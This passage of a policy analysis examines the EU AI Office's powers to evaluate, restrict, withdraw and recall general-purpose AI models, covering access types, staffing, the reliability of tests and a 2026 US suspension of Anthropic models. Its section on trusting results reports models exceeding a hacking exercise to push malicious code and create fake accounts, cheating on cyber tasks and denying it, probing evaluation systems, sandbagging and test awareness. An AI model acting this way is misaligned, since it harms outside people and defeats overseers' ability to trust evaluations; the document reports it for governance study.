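The compliance ground could lead to disputes about what "insufficient" means. Suppose a company sends 400 accurate pages on its model's hacking ability. The company could argue that the Office has enough information and no reason to test the model. The Office could answer that it can't judge the company's tests without repeating some of them. That seems the better argument, since a company's own account can't show whether it tested properly. For a systemic-risk model, the Office can avoid the dispute by investigating the risk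 instead. The compliance ground probably matters more for smaller models, for example if the Office suspects that a provider has misled its business customers about what a model can do.

On either ground, the Office must consult the Board before evaluating a model, but the Board cannot veto the evaluation. Article 92 sets no deadline for the Board's reply. Because the Board represents 27 governments, a planned evaluation may not stay secret for long.

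Before requesting access, the Office may open a structured dialogue about the company's internal testing, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. This should save time, because officials can learn which versions of the model exist and which dangerous abilities the company has already tested for. It also warns the company that the model may be tested. The company might then fix a real weakness, or it might only train the model to refuse the particular questions that officials seemed interested in.

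A request for access must state its purpose, as a request for information must, and also give reasons, so the provider will know roughly what worries the Office before testing starts. Article 92 doesn't limit how long an evaluation can take or require the Office to publish its findings. If the result raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk.

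### What kinds of access the Commission can demand

Under Article 2 of the implementing regulation of July 2026, the Commission's decision must specify the technical means, tools and components it wants, the conditions of access and the time limit. It can also set minimum requirements for performance, latency (how quickly the model responds) and throughput (how much work it can handle at once). These requirements matter because an evaluator may need to try thousands of prompts or run an agent for many hours, and a company that allowed only fifty requests a day could make the evaluation useless without refusing access.

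The European Commission also bars providers from imposing technical or other constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". That should rule out strict usage limits, and probably the automatic account bans that a customer would get for repeatedly asking about nerve agents. Providers must give access without undue delay and within the time limit.

The regulation lists several kinds of access, and the Commission can ask for as much as the provider's own employees have. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission can't automatically demand full access. It would need to work out what it could learn from each kind of access.

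An application programming interface, or API, lets software send requests to a model and receive answers. It's the easiest kind of access to arrange. An evaluator can use it to measure how well the model does on a set of tasks and how easily someone can get around its refusals. If customers use the same API, the evaluator also sees the safeguards they encounter. But a refusal through an API is as hard for the Office to interpret as it is for the scientific panel. The provider may also hide the model's written reasoning or use a filter that blocks requests before they reach the model.

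The regulation doesn't define "internal access". It presumably means using the model as staff do, which could include versions without safeguards, earlier versions from the same training run, and the full text of the model's reasoning. For many dangerous abilities, this looks like the most useful kind of access for the effort involved. If experts try hard and still can't get a version without safeguards to help design a pathogen, the released version is unlikely to help either. If they succeed, the evaluator knows that public safety depends on the safeguards and can test those separately.

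Article 92 names only two kinds of technical access, APIs and source code. Source code would show an evaluator how the company trained the model, how the model's filters work and how the company scored its own tests. An evaluator might find, for instance, that the company's scoring program counted a partly successful attack as a failure. The code would reveal little about what the model can do, because a model's abilities come mostly from training, not from instructions a programmer wrote.

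Those abilities are stored in the weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. An evaluator with access to the weights could train the model a little further so that it stops refusing requests, and find out what an attacker who stole it could do. The evaluator could also study the model's internal activity with interpretability tools, which try to identify what a model is representing at a given moment. This might reveal that the model had detected something that it left out of its written output.

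The weights are also what a developer most needs to protect. The regulation requires "access" to them but contains no mention of handing over a copy, so evaluators could work on the company's own machines. That would reduce the risk of theft, and the Office wouldn't have to find hardware that can run a very large model.

With access to the hosting infrastructure, an evaluator could also check which version of the model customers receive, whether the filters the company described are switched on, and how well the company protects the weights. Without this access, the Office might test one model while the public used a slightly different one.

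The regulation also lets the Commission ask to inspect and change the "system state" during an interaction. An evaluator might pause an AI agent partway through a task, alter its memory and let it continue. Suppose an agent behaves well after noting that the server it is working on looks fake. The evaluator could delete that note, make the server look more realistic and see whether the agent still behaves well.

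The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. If the provider could read the evaluators' questions, it could train its next model to handle those questions and leave similar ones untouched. It might also recognise the evaluators' account and give it a safer version of the model. Without these logs, however, the provider would have no record of its own against which to check a disputed finding. The Office would need to keep careful records for the finding to survive a challenge.

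Interviews would help evaluators make sense of all this. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations. But neither Article 92 nor Article 2 of the regulation mentions interviews, so it isn't clear that an engineer would have to answer evaluators' questions.

Even with complete access, the AI Office might not learn why a company considered its model safe. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that a safety claim also rests on decisions about what "safe" means, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing. Companies don't have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make them visible without telling companies how to decide. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside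 the leading developers, which might also help, because the teams could ask why a company is stopping its tests when it makes that decision. But a team that works inside a developer for years could start to adopt the developer's views.

### Outside experts

The Commission must normally publish a call for expressions of interest, with selection criteria, before it appoints independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It can use a call to set up a standing list and appoint people from that list without another procedure, which would be much quicker when a new model causes concern. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It can also put the work out to tender under the EU's ordinary procurement rules, which would suit a long testing programme that needs a whole laboratory.

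When it judges an expert's independence, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any provider, including the one under evaluation, over at least the previous 12 months, and any earlier appointments by the Commission. Experts must publish the same kind of declaration of interests as panel members and remain independent throughout the appointment.

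The regulation requires the Commission to take these ties into account but doesn't say that any one of them disqualifies an expert. The Commission could still appoint a testing firm that worked for a rival developer six months earlier. This flexibility is probably necessary. Christoph describes the unit that supervises systemic-risk models as small and the pool of qualified independent evaluators as "thinner still". People often learn to test the most capable models by working with the companies that build them, so a strict ban on recent contracts would exclude many qualified evaluators.

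Experts must keep what they see confidential, and the Commission has to assess their security arrangements before appointing them. That may exclude some academic groups that are excellent at designing tests but can't protect sensitive material from foreign intelligence services.

A provider can object that an expert lacks the necessary competence or independence. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves this. It may also do so if a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information. The regulation doesn't pause the evaluation while the Commission considers an objection, so a provider can't easily object just to gain time.

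### Whether the Office has enough people

A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that 38 of the Office's 145 staff worked in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. Other counts differ slightly. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) puts the unit that evaluates the most capable models at 36 people. Henna Virkkunen told members of the European Parliament that the figure was over 40 and that most of these staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A team with those skills should be able to test a model's hacking ability, but it would probably need outside help to judge whether a model gives useful advice on growing a virus.

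Besides testing models, the safety team has to talk to companies and read their reports. Suppose an evaluation takes six people three months. Half of the team, doing nothing else, could then evaluate about twelve models a year. That might cover the leading developers' main releases, but not every update, and it would leave nobody free for an emergency. Evaluating one narrow risk would take less time, and a thorough evaluation could easily take more.

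The AI Office has good reason to be selective. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement, and that they should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Touzet also warned against ignoring biological risks and loss of control just because there had been no visible warning.

The AI Office should gain more staff, but slowly. In November 2025 it planned to hire another 53 people to centralise enforcement of the Act and run a regulatory sandbox, a scheme for trying out AI systems under supervision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*). By July 2026 the Commission was proposing 38 additional posts for its new enforcement tasks, subject to the EU's 2027 budget, though some press coverage presented them as a new team about to start work. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New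 AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a similar figure of about 40 more positions across the safety and compliance units during 2027.

The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. If the Office filled all 38 posts and assigned them to the two relevant teams, those teams would have 110 people. Fewer than that would be available for this work, because the compliance team also works on other parts of the Act. The July 2026 amendments gave the Office more AI systems to supervise, and Christoph expected this to strain its resources further. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, already wanted at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units. In May 2026, five members from different political groups wrote to the Commission that the Office's resources didn't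 seem to match the scale and complexity of its tasks.

Money for posts wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because the Office has had trouble filling the posts it has. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes the situation in autumn 2025. Advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, with low taxes, while technical staff at the leading developers could earn millions. Recruitment took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff had to be EU citizens, and there was political pressure to balance nationalities. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent was very small and that many people in it had moved to the United States or didn't want to live in Brussels.

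The Office had more than 125 staff at that time and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of 2025, for a total of about 160, but had only 145 the following July. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still vacant in autumn 2025. Alessandro Abate, a professor at the University of Oxford, had filled it by the time enforcement began. The Office has attracted some strong people, including a researcher from Oxford and the RAND Corporation and a specialist from the UK's AI Security Institute, but at least two of its staff moved to the UK institute in 2025.

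### The comparison with the UK

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests the most capable models. It had around 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. It started with £100 million, more than double the €46.5 million that Transformer reports for the AI Office. It can pay above normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. It has no law to enforce, so its staff can spend their time on research. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts more than 30 advanced systems that the institute studied over two years.

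Developers can stop cooperating with AISI, which lacks the Office's legal powers, but the Commission can fine them for refusing to cooperate. The Next Web reports that before August 2026, the Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency. Virkkunen told Parliament that access would become mandatory, where necessary, once the Office had its full powers.

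AISI may still see a model before the Office does, because it tests models before release by agreement with their developers. Article 92 doesn't mention unreleased models, and the Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The Office might therefore have to wait until release day to compel access to a model that AISI had been testing for weeks. According to the same reporting, the Office was still building the technical expertise it needs for enforcement.

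The obvious solution is for the AI Office and the UK's AISI to work together. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that their mandates overlap and considers which tasks they could collaborate on, coordinate or keep separate. Sharing methods should be fairly easy, and both the EU and the UK belong to an international network that works on evaluation methods. Sharing results is probably harder, because a company may hesitate to give AISI voluntary early access if it expects the findings to reach a regulator that can fine it.

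### How far to trust the results

Tests could still mislead a larger team. It's easier to find out what a model can do than what it will do. To learn whether a model can break into a certain kind of network, an evaluator builds one and asks the model to try. To learn whether it would do so without permission, the evaluator has to give it the chance in a situation it takes seriously. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls this "a significantly harder scientific problem" and describes the available tests as still nascent.

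AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reports that models increasingly notice that they may be in a test. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96% of cases. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, also gives this figure.

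In 96% of cases, Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being tested, so the evaluators got very few examples of how it behaves when the idea of a test doesn't come up. If the model behaved differently in those few cases, it would be hard to tell whether the difference was due to chance. The figure doesn't mean that the model was pretending to be good in the other cases. It may not have believed it was being tested, and even if it did, it may have behaved no differently.

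Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2 come closer to measuring an effect. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong forum post, cheema (2026) discusses the company's published results. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored how strongly the model's internal activity connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The score reached the threshold for such a connection in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Anthropic models. This doesn't contradict the 96%, since noticing a possible test is more common than acting on it. cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimated the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Without those estimates, an outsider can't know how much to discount a good result.

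Experts can also disagree about the same evidence. After an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during a test, newer models behaved better. AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The AI Office could face the same question whenever a company tells it that a new version has solved a problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common, and its models' covert capabilities stronger, than the company believes.

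The incident also shows that a test can go wrong by affecting people outside it. AISI had given Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and with the safeguards against cyber misuse turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found that this caused no real-world harm, and has since worked extensively on the security and monitoring of its tests.

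An experienced government laboratory with far more technical staff than the AI Office lost control of an exercise, and the Office should learn from this before it tests agents itself. It should be especially careful about having a provider's logging switched off, because those logs may be what alerts someone that an agent has escaped. If evaluators need privacy from the company, they should set up their own monitoring first.

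When AISI's researchers recreated the exercise in simulation, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in models from other developers and recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought the situation was simulated.

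Bad test results seem more informative than good ones. If a model attacks a hospital network in a test, its belief that the hospital was fake only partly excuses the attack, because it might believe the same about a real hospital. If it leaves the network alone, that may be because it suspected a test. An evaluation can therefore give the Office good reason to think that a company's self-assessment was too optimistic, but it is much worse at confirming that the company was right.

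Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, because a model that finds the answer key can score well without having the skill being tested. A model can also look less capable than it is by deliberately doing badly. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five leading models all cheated when AISI tested them on cyber tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. AISI describes its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some attempts. In one exercise that was impossible to solve because it was badly configured, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert.

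Evaluators catch much of this by reading models' written reasoning, but this method is becoming less reliable. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight might weaken as models improve. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected. An evaluation method that works now may need replacing within a year, which is difficult for the AI Office because it takes months to hire someone.

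The Office can partly make up for these problems by choosing the right kind of access to the model. An evaluator who has only an API sees the model's answers and perhaps some of its reasoning. One who can study the weights or internal activity has a better chance of noticing when the model has recognised a test, as Anthropic's investigators did. The Office should probably ask for this deeper access when it wants to know how a model will behave, and accept less when it only wants to measure an ability. It would need people who can analyse a model's internals, and they are among the hardest to recruit.

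The timing of tests also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* discusses a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before using Mythos Preview more widely internally. The most worrying behaviour emerged only later, during monitored use by staff, because long tasks on real networks are hard to reproduce in a short test. The institute concludes that testing before release is still necessary but that control should rely more on staged release, live data and incident handling. This suits the AI Office quite well, since it can evaluate a model more than once and long after release. It could start from past incidents and test whether the current version would repeat the behaviour.

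## How a model can be changed, restricted, withdrawn or recalled

An evaluation can tell the AI Office what is wrong with a model, but it doesn't oblige the provider to fix anything. For that the Commission needs Article 93, which is three short paragraphs long and leaves several important points open. Under the European Commission's text of the Article, it may, "where necessary and appropriate", request a provider to:

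- take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- implement mitigation measures, if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level;
- restrict the supply of the model on the market, withdraw the model or recall it.

The Act doesn't list the possible mitigation measures. They would presumably include stronger filters, further training to make the model refuse dangerous requests, limits on the tools it can use, and better protection of its weights.

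### The missing reference to Article 55

The provision that lets the Commission require compliance lists the general duties in Articles 53 and 54 but not the safety duties in Article 55. The Commission can therefore order a provider to publish a proper summary of its training content, but it's not clear that it can order a provider to run a skipped test for biological-weapons risks.

A provider would argue that legislators left Article 55 out on purpose, since they did include it in the power to request documents. That power refers to "Articles 53 and 55" in the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*. Legislators may have left it out here because they wanted the Office to test a model before telling its developer to change it. It's usually obvious whether a company has published a summary, but much harder to tell whether it has done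 enough to reduce a systemic risk.

The Commission could reply that Article 88, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, gives it exclusive powers to enforce all of Chapter V, including Article 55. It would be odd if the Commission could fine a company for breaching a duty but couldn't tell the company to comply. Christoph reads Article 93 broadly, as a power to make a provider "comply with its obligations" once the Office finds non-compliance, but doesn't discuss the missing reference.

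The provider seems to have the better argument on the wording, since a general power to enforce a chapter doesn't normally add items to a specific list of measures. But the gap matters less because the Commission can still fine a provider for breaching Article 55, and a large fine for not testing a model would probably lead the provider to start testing it. A poor risk assessment would also give the Office a good reason to evaluate the model, which could lead to a mitigation order.

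The gap is most awkward for safety duties that have little to do with how the model behaves. If a provider repeatedly fails to report serious incidents, an evaluation might find nothing wrong with the model. The Commission then couldn't order mitigation, and it would be hard to justify taking the model off the market over reporting failures, so it would have to rely on a fine.

### Different conditions for mitigation and withdrawal

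The Commission can order mitigation only after an evaluation, apparently even if the provider's own documents already describe the danger. If a company replies to an information request by admitting that a common jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) defeats its filters, the Office would still have to consult the Board and evaluate the model before requiring a fix. The Act sets no minimum length for an evaluation, so repeating the company's own test might be enough.

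Restriction, withdrawal and recall are the most drastic measures but have the fewest written conditions. They don't require an evaluation, a finding of systemic risk or even a model with systemic risk. Read literally, Article 93 would let the Commission withdraw a fairly small model over a breach of copyright duties if this was "necessary and appropriate".

One defence of the literal reading is that there may be no time for an evaluation in an emergency. If criminals are using a model to break into hospital networks, it makes sense to stop supplying the model before studying it, because a requirement to evaluate it first could delay action by weeks.

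The alternative is to treat withdrawal as a last resort, available only when milder measures have failed or obviously would. Christoph describes the Office's powers as designed to escalate, with restriction, withdrawal or recall reserved for "the most extreme case". EU product law offers some support for this approach. Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 on market surveillance, as published by EUR-Lex (2024), provides for the withdrawal or recall of a product that presents a serious risk if no other effective means can eliminate the risk. The authority must judge the risk by assessing the hazard and how likely it is to occur. The AI Act doesn't apply these rules to models, but a court could use them as a guide to what "necessary" means.

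The Commission could also use restriction to avoid the conditions for mitigation. For example, it might tell a provider to stop offering a model in the EU until the provider adds a certain filter, without having evaluated whether the model needs one. EU legislators dealt with a similar problem for AI systems in July 2026. Under a recital to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Office may not use a general power to get around the limits on a related specific power. The recital doesn't cover Article 93, but a provider could use the same reasoning in court.

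The most natural reading is that the Commission can withdraw a model without an evaluation but must be able to show that no milder measure would work. It will often need an evaluation to show this, unless an incident has already made the danger clear.

### Why a request works as an order

The European Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93, so a provider can't safely decline, despite the word "request".

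Fining the provider is also the most the Commission can do directly. It cannot switch a model off itself, so it depends on the provider to carry out the measure. Article 93 doesn't let it order a cloud company or a download site to stop supplying the model instead. Relying on the provider should work well with a large company that has many European customers and so a lot to lose, but it may work badly with a small foreign developer that gives its model away and has no assets in the EU.

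The provider has a right to be heard before the Commission requests a measure. Article 94, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, applies one provision of the market surveillance regulation to providers of general-purpose models, with the necessary adaptations. Under that provision, the Commission must state the exact grounds for the measure, tell the provider how to challenge it and by what deadline, and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond beforehand.

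In an urgent case, the Commission can act before hearing the provider if health, safety or another public interest protected by the law requires it. It must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. An urgent withdrawal could therefore take effect almost at once, while an ordinary one would take at least two weeks from the day the Commission told the provider of its plans.

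Article 94 gives the model's provider a right to a hearing, which is separate from the structured dialogue that the Office may open before requesting a measure. The provider might use the hearing to dispute a test result, suggest a cheaper fix or explain that hospitals rely on the model. The article doesn't extend this right to anyone else, including companies that have built products on the model, even if they would lose more from a withdrawal than the provider would.

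### Binding commitments

If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to implement mitigation measures during the structured dialogue, the Commission may make those commitments binding and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". A company might promise, for example, to offer advanced hacking functions only to customers it has vetted, and to send the Office the results of monthly jailbreak tests.

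The Act doesn't require an evaluation before the Commission accepts commitments, so the Commission can obtain by agreement a change it couldn't yet order. This is useful for an office with few evaluators. The company gets certainty and avoids a finding against it. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can offer remedies to settle an investigation without a finding of infringement.

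The weakness of relying on commitments is that a company can offer measures that sound impressive but require little of it, and the Office may not know enough about the model to tell whether they would work. Christoph warned that if the first dialogues produced only vague assurances, other providers would conclude that the Office was reluctant to confront them. A useful commitment would need to be specific enough to test. A promise that a named set of attacks will succeed less than 1% of the time might be specific enough, but "We will strengthen our safeguards" is not.

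The European Commission can reopen proceedings that it has closed. The grounds in its implementing regulation include:

- the provider has broken its commitments;
- the measures have proved ineffective;
- the decision to close rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information;
- the systemic risks of the model have changed significantly.

A change in risk may turn out to be the most important ground. A filter that works in January can fail in March because someone has published a new jailbreak, even if the company has kept all its promises. The company might also give the model new tools that make an old weakness much more dangerous.

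However, these grounds apply to proceedings the Commission opened with a view to a fine. If a provider offers commitments before any proceedings exist, there is nothing to reopen. The Commission could presumably open a first case, but the provider would point to the declaration that there were no further grounds for action. The Commission could avoid this dispute by writing the conditions for further action into its original decision.

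It's also uncertain whether the Commission can fine a provider just for breaking a commitment. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a measure "requested" under Article 93, but a commitment is something the provider offers. The Commission would surely argue that a commitment becomes a requested measure once the Commission makes it binding. A court might agree, since a binding commitment would have little force without a penalty, but courts tend to read penalty clauses narrowly. If the Commission lost, it could still pursue the provider for any underlying breach of Article 55.

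The July 2026 amendments on AI systems avoid this problem by expressly allowing the Office to fine a company for breaking a binding commitment. They also require the Office to publish the main content of the decision. Article 93 has no such requirement for models, so the public might never learn what a developer had promised, even though outside researchers are often the ones who discover that a safeguard has stopped working.

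### Interim measures before a case opens

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings. The Commission must first find, on an initial look at the evidence, that the provider has infringed the Act, and the matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The measures can include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market".

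This wording could cover an unreleased model, which would bring the EU closer to being able to block a launch than anything else in its rules for models. The Commission would still have to find an infringement before release. It might find one if a developer trained a very large model and never notified the Commission, since the notification deadline can pass well before release. A breach of the safety duties might be harder to establish. The definition of a general-purpose model in the European Commission's *Article 3* excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a developer would argue that its unreleased model was still at that stage.

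The regulation sets no maximum duration for interim measures and no specific penalty for ignoring them. Article 101 mentions only measures requested under Article 93.

More fundamentally, the Commission may not have had the authority to create this power. Section 5 of Chapter IX, which contains its powers over model providers, doesn't mention interim measures. The Commission introduced them in an implementing regulation, and under EU law an implementing act may work out the details of a law but can't add to it. The regulation relies on Article 92(6) of the Act, which concerns the arrangements for evaluations, and Article 101(6), which concerns "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may lead to a fine. An order to keep a model off the market is hard to describe as a detail of either, especially when the Commission issues it before any proceedings begin. The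 regulation's recitals don't explain the power.

The Commission's best argument is that the implementing regulation only combines two existing powers and adds a safeguard, the initial finding of infringement. Article 93 already lets the Commission restrict a model without an evaluation, and Article 94 already lets it act before a hearing in urgent cases. A 1980 precedent also supports the Commission. In a case brought by the retailer Camera Care, the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases, although the regulation then in force didn't mention them. The Court reasoned that the Commission's power to end infringements might otherwise become ineffective.

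A provider could answer that legislators now write such powers into the law when they want them. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, expressly allows the Commission to order interim measures, but the AI Act, which came two years later, does not.

Whether an interim order would survive a legal challenge might depend on what the Commission ordered. A temporary halt to supply would have a reasonable chance, because the Commission could have requested much the same thing under Article 93. An order to retrain the model or add filters seems more likely to fail, since Article 93 allows mitigation orders only after an evaluation. The Commission would be safer basing an urgent halt directly on Articles 93 and 94, with the implementing regulation only as additional support.

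### What withdrawal and recall mean for a model

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawing a system means trying to stop its further supply on the market. Recalling one means trying to get it back, take it out of service or disable its use after it has reached deployers, the organisations and professionals that use it. The July 2026 amendments added definitions to the same Article but left these two unchanged, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows.

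The obvious approach is to apply the definitions to models by analogy, so that withdrawal would stop further supply and recall would deal with what the provider has already supplied. The Act does define "making available on the market" for models as well as systems, as supply for use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. How much each measure could achieve depends on where the copies of the model are.

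These measures are easiest to apply to a model that runs only on computers the provider controls, because customers use it through a website or an API and never hold a copy. The provider can withdraw the model by refusing requests from the EU. This also cuts off existing customers, so a recall would add almost nothing. A restriction could be more selective. The provider might keep the model available for ordinary writing and coding but switch off its ability to run programs unattended, or limit that ability to vetted security firms.

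Even here the effect would be limited. The provider would have to identify its EU customers, probably from billing details and internet addresses, and some people would get around this. The measure would also apply only to the EU market, so if the model could help someone attack a European power grid, an attacker outside the EU could still use it. The developer could also keep running the model internally.

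An order to withdraw a model should name the versions it covers. The Commission counts everything from the same large pre-training run as one model, so an order to withdraw "the model" might remove a dozen products, including older versions that had caused no trouble. If only the latest version was dangerous, an order covering all of them would be difficult to defend as necessary.

Withdrawing a model is harder when other firms have built it into their products. If these products send their requests to the provider's computers, the provider can still cut them off, but a translation service or a hospital's note-taking software might stop working that day. The Commission could reduce the damage by giving customers time to switch to another model, but the dangerous one would then stay in use for longer. For a flaw that only skilled hackers can exploit, it might be better to restrict new customers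 and the riskiest functions first.

Some firms run a copy of the model on their own computers under a licence. The provider can't switch those copies off, so it would have to ask the firms to stop using them, end their licences where the contracts allow it, and perhaps supply a safer replacement. Article 93 applies only to the provider, so the Commission couldn't use it to order the firms to cooperate. A firm that had modified the model heavily enough might itself be the provider of a new model, and the Commission would then need to send that firm a separate request.

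Recall largely stops working once a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) makes the general point that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls then work only at the right chokepoints. The developer can delete the files from its own site and ask sharing platforms such as Hugging Face to do the same. This would stop many casual users from getting the model, but people who already have copies could keep them, share them or strip out the safeguards. A hobbyist who shared a copy might not be making it available on the market in the legal sense, because that requires a commercial activity.

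The definition of recall helps the developer, because a recall is a measure "aiming to achieve" the return or disabling of a system. A developer that did everything it reasonably could might therefore comply without recovering a single copy. It would also be hard to fine a company for intentionally or negligently failing to do the impossible. Legislators accepted a similar limit in July 2026 when they banned certain systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. Under a recital to the amending regulation, the corrective measures expected of a provider should be reasonable given how it released the system, including through "open-source releases".

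Mitigation has the same weakness, since a developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone install it. The Commission's powers over open-weight models are therefore much more effective before publication than after. But before publication, the Commission normally has only the developer's notification and whatever else the developer has chosen to share, and the legal basis for its power to stop a release is doubtful. If the developer's self-assessment is wrong, the Commission will probably find out too late for a withdrawal to do much.

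### The US withdrawal of June 2026

The US government has already used export controls to force a leading developer to take models off the market. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the same day that the company was removing both models for all users. It couldn't check users' nationality in real time, according to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy in Focus. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards, and the models returned on 1 July.

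The directive didn't give details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, which consisted essentially of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company replied that the technique had found only minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" for that reason. It also argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks probably isn't currently possible, so the same standard would halt almost every new release in the industry. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but its point about other models is serious, because withdrawing one model doesn't remove a capability that several competitors also sell.

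Much of the legal criticism concerned the use of export law. The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells a specific exporter that it needs a licence. Just Security explains that the department has long had this power but had never used it so broadly. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) says the order stretches technology-transfer laws to cover the mere use of a model. Tech Policy Press notes that export controls traditionally assume that something crosses a border, whereas Anthropic's models typically stay on servers in the United States while customers abroad send them requests. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog concludes that the department probably couldn't have relied on its list of controlled items instead, because in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have added model weights to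 the list.

The EU wouldn't have this difficulty. Its definition of making a model available covers supply for use on the EU market, wherever the servers are. The Commission could also limit a measure to customers in the EU, and a company can estimate a customer's location much more easily than their nationality. A provider could therefore withdraw a model only in the EU, although it might choose to withdraw it globally if separating its customers proved too difficult.

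The procedure would also differ, because the Commission would have to give exact grounds and normally hear the company first. In an emergency it could act as quickly as the US government did, but it would then have to hear the company and review its decision promptly. In its statement, Anthropic called for a similar power to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

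However, some of the criticism of the American system would also apply in Europe. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the United States has enormous power over the most advanced models but no coherent standard for when to use it. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system". By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was describing the American arrangements as a de facto licensing system whose framework the administration hadn't released. Article 93 has better procedural safeguards, but "necessary and appropriate" is also a weak standard. The Commission could make its decisions more predictable by publishing the kinds of evidence that would lead it to restrict or withdraw a model.

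The episode also suggests how a European case might end. The US government took the models away, then returned them in exchange for new safeguards. The Commission could do much the same by halting supply and then negotiating commitments. The company would be under great pressure to agree quickly, which would help if the danger was real. But if the Commission was mistaken about the danger, the company might accept unnecessary restrictions to get its product back.

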